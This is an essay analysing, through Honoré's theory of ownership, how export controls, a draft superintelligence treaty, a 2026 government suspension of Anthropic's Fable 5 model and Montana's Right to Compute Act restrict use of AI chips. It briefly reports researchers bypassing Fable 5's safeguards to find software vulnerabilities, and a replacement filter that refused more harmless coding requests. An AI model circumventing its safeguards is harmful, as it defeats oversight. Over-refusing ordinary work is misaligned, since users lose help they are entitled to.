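The US government already restricts what some owners may do with AI chips, though mostly when the chips or the people using them are abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export license. Exporting the most advanced AI chips to certain countries requires one, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS also has end-use controls, which require a license depending on what the exporter knows about the buyer's purpose. These are closer to Honoré's ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use, because they restrict a chip's use for one purpose but not for others.

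### A transfer in which nothing moves

In May 2025, a policy statement applied US end-use controls to AI training (BIS, 2025). It warned companies that they may need a license if they know that someone will use their chips to train a model for a customer based in China, Macau or certain other countries, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

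The warning also covers chips that left the United States long ago, because BIS treats a change in a chip's end use as a "transfer". Suppose a Malaysian cloud company bought chips to forecast rainfall and now wants to let a Chinese firm use them to train a model for military intelligence. The company may need permission from the US government, even though it owns the chips outright and they stay in the same racks.

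A cloud company's promise never to look at a customer's work would be a poor defense here, since BIS forbids companies to "self-blind" to avoid needing a license. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that BIS did not issue its guidance as a regulation. The guidance still matters legally because it gives exporters knowledge that can trigger a license requirement, so they can't easily claim that they suspected nothing.

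These controls define a harm fairly precisely, but they do little about a reckless developer at home. If the director trains a dangerous model in Texas for his own American company, he exports nothing. The Biden administration wrote a broader rule that capped chip exports to many countries and would have controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

### Checking where a chip is

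No American law yet requires AI chips to carry a device or undergo inspections that verify their location. The leading proposal, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop smuggling to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want to add to the annual defense bill.

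The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that go abroad. The department could choose audits at the buyer's site, for example, or require chips to answer a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometers of the sender. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

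Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could hide evidence before the auditors arrive. The location signal can show that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, but not whether it is forecasting the weather or training a model for an intelligence agency. The bill would therefore do much more to enforce rules about who may have chips than rules about how they may use them.

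### Two models withdrawn for nineteen days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organizations. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It could not check users' nationality in real time.

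The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger.

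The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether letting someone use a model counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights. Export rules traditionally haven't covered cloud services. Rozenshtein notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied.

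The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also offered the government earlier access to future models.

Anthropic kept its weights throughout and could go on training other models. In Honoré's terms, it temporarily lost much of the right to manage its models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process for doing so.

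### Whether this amounts to licensing

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary" framework for testing advanced models before release. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway, though he concedes that no single step did so. But two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products will not feel free to refuse such a request.

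The government's language supports Conner. When the controls on Fable ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Analysts elsewhere on the political spectrum agree with Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as a licensing regime in practice, not a voluntary one.

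However, the arrangement lacks much of what makes a licensing system tolerable. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor can read the standards before it applies. By October, the government had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, as Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions*. An owner therefore can't tell whether a use is forbidden until an official tells him.

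Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries that secret discretion invites abuse, since a president could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to label the company a security risk, so the fear of favoritism is reasonable even if the concern about cyberattacks was sincere.

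### The draft agreement of November 2025

The June order concerned finished models, but a much more ambitious proposal would regulate the chips before anyone trains a model on them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. They want the United States and China to lead the agreement, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet.

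The draft treats training runs according to the total number of computing operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is very low, at a tenth of the one in the European Union's AI Act and a hundredth of those in California and New York. Those laws only require developers who pass the threshold to report and take care. The director's lab, with 50,000 rented chips, would reach the treaty's threshold in about 14 hours. Training Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA, took roughly twice as many operations as the threshold, so the treaty would have banned it.

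A second limit would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, as in the earlier example, 16 of them would need almost five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The limit would therefore work well against a single hidden cluster attempting a large run, but not against a smaller run that should have had approval. A hundred such clusters could also reach the upper threshold in 18 days if they could share the work over the internet without losing speed.

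Owners could keep using their chips inside the monitored facilities for inference with existing models. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later do some of this checking, which would allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections.

### What the owner would have left

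The table applies Honoré's list to someone who owns a large cluster of chips under the draft agreement. Several entries are inferences from the agreement's general scheme.

| Incident | Effect | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Shrinks greatly | Chips stay in a monitored facility, open to inspectors |
| Use | Shrinks | Inference continues; large training runs stop |
| Management | Shrinks | Owner picks customers, but can't let them do restricted training |
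| Income | Survives | Owner keeps what permitted uses earn |
| Capital | Shrinks | Owner would have to account for chips he scraps |
| Security | Survives | Chips remain his while he complies |
| Transmissibility | Shrinks | Buyers must keep the chips within the monitoring system |
| Absence of term | Survives | Title has no end date |
| Prohibition of harmful use | Grows | Covers large runs whether or not anyone can show they are harmful |
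| Liability to execution | Survives | Creditors can take the chips, subject to the same limits |
| Residuary character | Survives | Owner gets leased chips back, and lost uses too if the treaty ends |

The owner keeps at least part of every incident of ownership but loses two important things, the liberty to train above the upper threshold and sole physical control of the chips. The loss of sole control weakens the right to possess, on which Honoré thought the whole structure of ownership rested.

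An exclusion theorist doesn't count a ban on large training runs as a loss of property. He has more reason to object to inspections, because a director who must let inspectors in whenever they like can no longer keep everyone away from his chips. A defender of full liberal ownership will object to both. Faraci and Jaworski's argument gives some support to the inspections, since an owner who prevents others from checking a danger has to make up for it somehow.

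The last incident in the table is good evidence that the director would still be the owner, because he would be free to train again if the treaty lapsed, without buying anything back from the state. But Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades, and AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the loss would probably be permanent for the chips he has now. Takings law would determine whether his government had to compensate him.

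### From banning harm to managing property

In discussing social control, Honoré listed liability for debts, taxation and expropriation alongside the prohibition of harmful use. None of these leaves a thing with its owner while officials choose what he does with it. A tax takes some of the owner's money but lets him decide how to earn it, while expropriation takes the thing itself and lets the state decide how to use it.

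Honoré did not claim the list was complete, but it helps explain why some restrictions on chips look like a ban on harm and others look like public management. A driver can obey the rule against running people over without consulting anybody. If he has to ask an official before each journey, the official has taken over part of what Honoré called the right to manage, even if the official nearly always says yes.

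By this standard, the flat prohibition above 10<sup>24</sup> operations is still a ban, although it covers far more than proven harm. The owner can comply on his own by counting his operations and stopping at the limit. The prohibition also applies to people who rent their chips, so it is a property-independent rule in Harris's sense. The approval requirement for smaller runs is closer to management, because the owner needs someone else's decision each time.

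How much closer this brings the chips to public property depends on the grounds for refusal. If an authority may refuse a run only because it is too dangerous, it is enforcing something like Honoré's prohibition in advance. If it may also refuse because the chips would do more good designing medicines, or because the president dislikes the company, it is deciding what someone else's property is for. In Waldron's terms, the director would still have the final decision about which customers to serve and which permitted programs to run, but not about a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. He would have lost more than the freedom to hurt people, though it would be an exaggeration to call his chips public property.

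The BIS end-use controls fit the idea of a harmful use best, because they concern specific harms and people who know about them. The June order fits it worst because, although its stated purpose was to prevent harm, Anthropic had no published standard to follow and regained its freedom only when officials approved the model.

### Runs that would have harmed nobody

The strongest complaint about the draft agreement is that most of the runs it forbids would harm nobody. Scher and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The agreement would have banned both. People have used both without the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, and developers have trained much larger models too. Critics can fairly say that a rule this broad is a precaution, and that the director is giving up harmless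 uses of his chips because of what someone else's run might do.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and that setting the threshold too high could be disastrous. The threshold also has to allow for better training methods, which produce more capable models from the same number of operations, so a size that is safe now may not be safe in five years.

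The reply is better than it may seem. We call DeepSeek-R1's training harmless because we know how it turned out. If regulators can't tell dangerous runs from safe ones beforehand, then as far as they know, every run of that kind carries the same risk. In that case a good outcome doesn't excuse the run, just as getting home safely doesn't excuse driving drunk.

But we forbid drunk driving because we know that drunk drivers crash much more often than sober ones. Not knowing which uses will cause harm isn't enough to justify forbidding them all. Nobody can tell in advance which kitchen knives will be used to stab someone, and we let people buy knives because hardly any are. The reply therefore needs some reason to think that dangerous runs are common enough, or terrible enough, to justify stopping all the others.

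Scher and colleagues give such a reason when they cite the view of many experts that future AI has around a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. If that is even roughly right, it is an excellent reason to stop the training runs most likely to lead to extinction. It is a weaker reason to stop a run the size of Evo 2's, because the estimate covers the whole future of AI, and most of the danger presumably comes from far more capable systems. The case for such a low threshold depends mainly on wanting a wide margin for error.

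Anthropic uses a similar margin with its own customers. It set Fable's filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that dangerous ones were less likely to get through. The company can hardly object in principle to a rule that stops harmless acts along with harmful ones. It can still object that the burdens are very different, because a customer whose request is blocked gets an answer from an older model, whereas a lab that may not train above 10<sup>24</sup> operations has no comparable alternative.

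The other main objection is that the agreement would give officials too much discretion. Scher and colleagues accept that it creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the risk is greater without it. Their agreement would also restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence, and those limits could expand. The limits apply even to people who own no chips, so no theory of ownership can justify them or rule them out.

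If nobody can identify the harmful runs in advance, officials can't either, so we should be suspicious of letting them decide case by case. They can check a run's size and perhaps its data, but they may be little better than the director at judging whether the resulting model will be safe. This ignorance is therefore a much better argument for a fixed threshold than for the approvals below it or an order like the one in June. Someone still has to set the threshold, and the draft allows the parties to change it later. But a government that lowers it to hurt one company must also stop every other company from training above it.

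## Montana's Right to Compute Act: ownership protected for lawful purposes

In 2025 Montana passed a law that makes it harder for its governments to limit computing, whether through thresholds or approvals. The governor signed the Right to Compute Act on April 16, after votes of 50–0 in the state senate and 61–38 in the house, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). So far the director has relied on his ownership of the chips. In Montana he could also rely on a statute about owning and using computers, but it protects him only if he uses them "for lawful purposes", and it isn't obvious what those words mean.

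### What the Act protects

The legislature presented the Act as following from the state constitution. In the Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025), it declared that the rights to property and free expression "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computers.

The constitution's list of property rights is shorter. The Montana Code Annotated's *Inalienable rights* (2025) mentions "acquiring, possessing and protecting property" but not using it, an omission an exclusion theorist would find natural. It adds that people who enjoy their rights "recognize corresponding responsibilities." The free speech clause, reproduced in the Montana University System's *Montana Constitution*, likewise makes speakers responsible for "all abuse of that liberty". Honoré would have approved of both conditions, but neither helps a court decide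 which uses of a computer are abuses.

Under the Act's main rule, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on people's ability to own computational resources or use them for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This closely resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights.

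The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) give the rule a very wide scope. Computational resources include any tool that facilitates digital or analog computation, from a slide rule to a data center. A restriction can be a law, permit or test that limits the "common or intended use" of the resources by their owner "or invitees". Invitees probably include a lab that trains on rented chips. But the Act binds only Montana's state and local governments, so it could not have helped Anthropic against the US Commerce Department's order in June.

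In Hohfeld's terms, the right to compute is mainly an immunity. The director already had the liberty to train any model that no rule forbade, and he already had a claim against thieves. The Act limits the power of Montana's governments to impose new duties on him.

### From an off switch to a written policy

The Act also contains a safety duty, which the legislature weakened before passing the bill. The table compares the bill as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it (Montana Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 212*, 2025) with the text that became law (Montana Legislature, *SB 212*, 2025).

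| Subject | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI controlling critical infrastructure | Whoever deploys it must be able to disable it and restore human control, and must test a fallback plan every year | Whoever deploys it must write a reasonable risk management policy afterwards |
| Systems covered by that duty | Any AI system | Only "critical" AI, with many exemptions |
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Protecting the public |
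| Fees | Count as restrictions | Not listed as restrictions |

Zolnikov himself asked for the weaker duty in an amendment to the bill. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company that lets AI run a power plant may write its policy after the AI has started running the plant. The company must consider recognized safety standards, but the Act doesn't require it to follow the policy or show the policy to anyone. The duty falls on whoever deploys a system, so it doesn't apply to training.

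The legislature gave four examples of a compelling interest: risk policies for critical infrastructure, fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances caused by the physical data center. The bill as introduced listed an off switch for critical infrastructure instead of a risk policy. The list is open-ended, so Montana could still argue that an off switch serves a compelling interest, but it would have to win that argument in court.

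The example of nuisance covers neighbors kept awake by a data center's cooling fans, but not people elsewhere whom a model might kill. The legislature knew about such dangers. One of the Act's introductory recitals acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". A recital imposes no duty, but a judge can use it to interpret the rest of the Act.

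### Which purposes are lawful

Suppose Montana bans a certain kind of training run, and the director complains that the ban restricts his use of computers. The state might reply that such runs are now unlawful, so he no longer has a lawful purpose and the Act doesn't protect him. On this circular reading, the Act protects only what the legislature has not yet forbidden, which people were already free to do.

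The tailoring test counts strongly against the circular reading. Every ban makes the banned use unlawful. If that were enough to remove the Act's protection, no ban would have to pass the test, and the legislature would have had no reason to write the test. The legislature also included "any law" among the government actions that must pass it. So a purpose should count as lawful if it would be lawful without the challenged restriction.

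This makes the phrase "lawful purposes" look like Honoré's ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use. The Act never protected using a computer to defraud people, and the state does not have to justify its fraud laws again each time it prosecutes someone who does. As in *Lucas*, the beachfront case, the limit comes from existing law rather than a new restriction.

But the Act's limit is narrower than Honoré's in two ways. First, it excludes only unlawful purposes, and a use can be harmful before any law forbids it. Second, taken literally, it depends on the user's purpose and not on the risk the use creates. A man who drives home drunk has a lawful purpose, which is to get home, and so does a developer who accepts a small chance of disaster to get a capable model. The limit would therefore deny protection to a director who trains a model to extort money from hospitals, but not to one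 who is merely reckless.

A court might read "lawful purposes" as "lawful uses", which is how the Act's supporters usually talk. Even then, the reckless director would lose the Act's protection only if some other law, such as a general law against endangering people, already forbade his run. If no other law did, the state would have to rely on the tailoring test.

The Act includes only part of the ninth incident. The state may argue the rest when it defends a restriction. In Honoré's account, an owner never has the liberty to use a thing harmfully, but an owner in Montana may have that liberty until the state justifies taking it away.

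### Who has to prove harm

The Act doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof, but a restriction has to be "demonstrably" necessary, and the government is the obvious party to demonstrate it. Supporters of similar laws agree. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators. Its lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, wrote in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the right "flips that burden onto the government".

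*The Right to Compute*, an essay praising Montana's law, explains how much the Act changes. American courts normally uphold an economic regulation if they can think of any reason it might serve a legitimate goal, even one the legislature never considered. The essay compares this to a manager who makes his sales staff write every letter by hand, without evidence that it helps. His boss upholds the policy because it might improve their writing. Montana's Act requires a legislature to produce evidence and show that it considered less restrictive rules, which is reasonable when a rule affects everyone who owns a computer.

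The Act is better read as requiring the state to have good evidence of danger, but not to wait until someone is hurt. A restriction can be demonstrably necessary to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. Montana's first example of a compelling interest is a policy for managing risks, and the Act's recital also concerns risks. Some supporters claim more than this wording justifies. In *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, Chinault told New Hampshire legislators that their bill, which is based on the same model, would require the state to show "demonstrable harm, not speculative risk".

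The burden of proof still matters a great deal when evidence is scarce. A lack of evidence hurts a reactor's owner, who needs a license, but helps the director under Montana's Act, because the state must satisfy a judge that his training run is dangerous.

The director's company also has most of the evidence. Montana could try to get it by requiring safety tests before large runs, but a mandatory test that restricts the use of chips is a government action under the Act, so the state would need evidence of danger to justify the test that was supposed to provide that evidence. A simple duty to report might avoid this problem, because it arguably doesn't restrict any use.

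### A ban on the director's run

Suppose Montana forbids training runs that have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, and there is good evidence that the director's next run would be one. The ban is a government action and the director's purpose is lawful, so the ban must pass the test. Preventing an expected thousand deaths is surely a compelling interest, though it isn't among the four examples.

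The director would then propose something less restrictive, perhaps guarding the weights better and letting outsiders test the model before its release. If these measures would reduce the danger to one in a billion, the ban is unnecessary and he should win. But if the main danger is that his company will lose control of the model while using it internally, a test before release would come too late, and the state should win if it can prove its estimate of the risk.

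Suppose Montana bans every run above a certain size. If the director objects that most of these runs would hurt nobody, the state can answer that no narrower rule would work, because nobody can tell which runs are dangerous. A similar argument succeeded in the case about eagle feathers, where the US Supreme Court left the choice of method to Congress. But Montana's Act requires the state to show that its method is necessary, which is hard to do without knowing how many of the banned runs are dangerous. The Act therefore leaves room for a ban on runs with a known danger, but very little for a precautionary threshold like the one in the draft treaty.

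Montana should be able to ban a training run that is known to be dangerous even if the director could do it in Wyoming, just as a state may stop someone from building a bomb on its territory even if he could easily build it elsewhere. The director can also argue that the ban is hard to call necessary, because people in Montana will be no safer if he moves the run to Wyoming. But if courts accepted this argument everywhere, no state could ban such a run, because a developer could always point to a neighboring state.

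### Whether the legislature has limited itself

The Act is an ordinary statute, so the legislature can amend or repeal it. If lawmakers wanted to ban the director's run, they could exempt the ban from the Act in the same bill. This gives them the same power that the circular reading would have, though they would at least have to use it openly.

The legislature's finding about the constitution doesn't prevent this, because judges have the final say on what the constitution means. The 2025 statute cannot create a constitutional right to compute that didn't already exist.

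Unlike the legislature, a county or state agency can't repeal the Act. The Act has no procedure for challenging a restriction, but the legislature placed it in a chapter on state actions that affect private property. CounselStack's *Right to compute* (2026) lists a section in that chapter on suits to invalidate state agencies' actions. The director's immunity therefore protects much better against an agency's permit rule than against a new law.

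### The bills that followed

ALEC adopted a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, on August 11, 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). The bill follows Montana's act almost word for word but omits the duty to write a risk policy for critical infrastructure. It still lists such policies as a compelling interest, so a state that copied the model could require them later.

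New Hampshire considered a constitutional amendment and a statute. The amendment would have protected people's freedom to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" (quoted in Thierer, *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, 2026). A House committee voted 17–0 against it (FastDemocracy, *relating to the right to compute*, 2025), and the full House killed it on January 7, 2026 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

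Two months later the same House passed HB 1124, a proposed statute with ALEC's definitions. The bill relies on the right to privacy as well as on property and expression, according to its text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026). The New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) shows a 15–0 committee vote in favor and passage by voice vote on March 11. The Senate sent the bill to interim study on May 14, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026). The House may have had unrelated reasons for treating the two proposals differently, but a legislature gives up much less by passing a statute than by amending the constitution.

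The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392* is more explicit than Montana's act about whom it would bind. It would apply to state agencies and local governments, but its definition of a state agency expressly excludes the legislature. It also protects "lawful use" rather than use for lawful purposes, which makes it easier to exclude from protection a reckless training run that some other law forbids. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*. In South Carolina, a similar bill went to a House committee in January 2026, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), and had apparently gone no further by June.

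### Permission, speech and property

Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, make the fullest case for these laws. They think people should not need the government's permission for lawful computing. They imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and a startup that can't release its software until it completes a vague licensing process. In both cases the government is regulating a tool without showing that anyone has misused it.

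They add that harmful conduct stays illegal, just as a driver who speeds while following Google Maps still gets a ticket. This is true, but it helps only where a law already forbids the conduct. Legislatures set speed limits to forbid a danger before it injured anyone in particular. If no law yet forbids a reckless training run, keeping existing law in force protects nobody from it.

The comparison with free speech is weaker than it looks. Keith Ammon, who sponsored New Hampshire's bill, compared combinations of logic gates, the basic components of computers, to combinations of letters. According to Business NH Magazine, he argued that the government should have to meet the same high standard before restricting either. But logic gates also control machines. The same computer can print a pamphlet or open the valves at a chemical plant, and the reasons for protecting the pamphlet don't apply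 to the valves. Free speech is also valuable because it protects unpopular speakers from the majority, but the Act lets governments regulate fraud, deepfakes and noisy data centers, which are mostly things a majority already dislikes.

Property is an even weaker basis for such a strict test, because American law does not usually protect the use of property so strongly. Zoning boards restrict what people may build on their own land without meeting anything like strict scrutiny. Takings law would normally give an owner only money, but Montana's Act would apparently let the owner defeat the restriction itself, which gives a chip more protection than a house. The legislature may have good reasons for this, but they must go beyond the fact that a chip is property.

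It is also unclear who gains most from such bills. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of leading internet businesses, supported New Hampshire's bill and called its test strict scrutiny. *HB1124* (2026), by the advocacy group NH Cornerstone, reports 96 public submissions against the bill and 11 for it. Chinault denies that such bills favor large companies, arguing that startups and students are the least able to afford permits and compliance.

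He is probably right about rules that apply to everyone who uses AI. But the California bill that he and Barkley give as an example of overreach used a computing threshold, and they concede that it was meant to affect only the largest developers. They reasonably worry that later laws would lower the threshold, but a student gains nothing today from protection against a limit that only a few companies could reach. A legislature could address both concerns by applying the strict test only to restrictions on computing below a certain size and leaving restrictions on the largest training runs to ordinary review. Neither Montana's Act nor the ALEC model does this.
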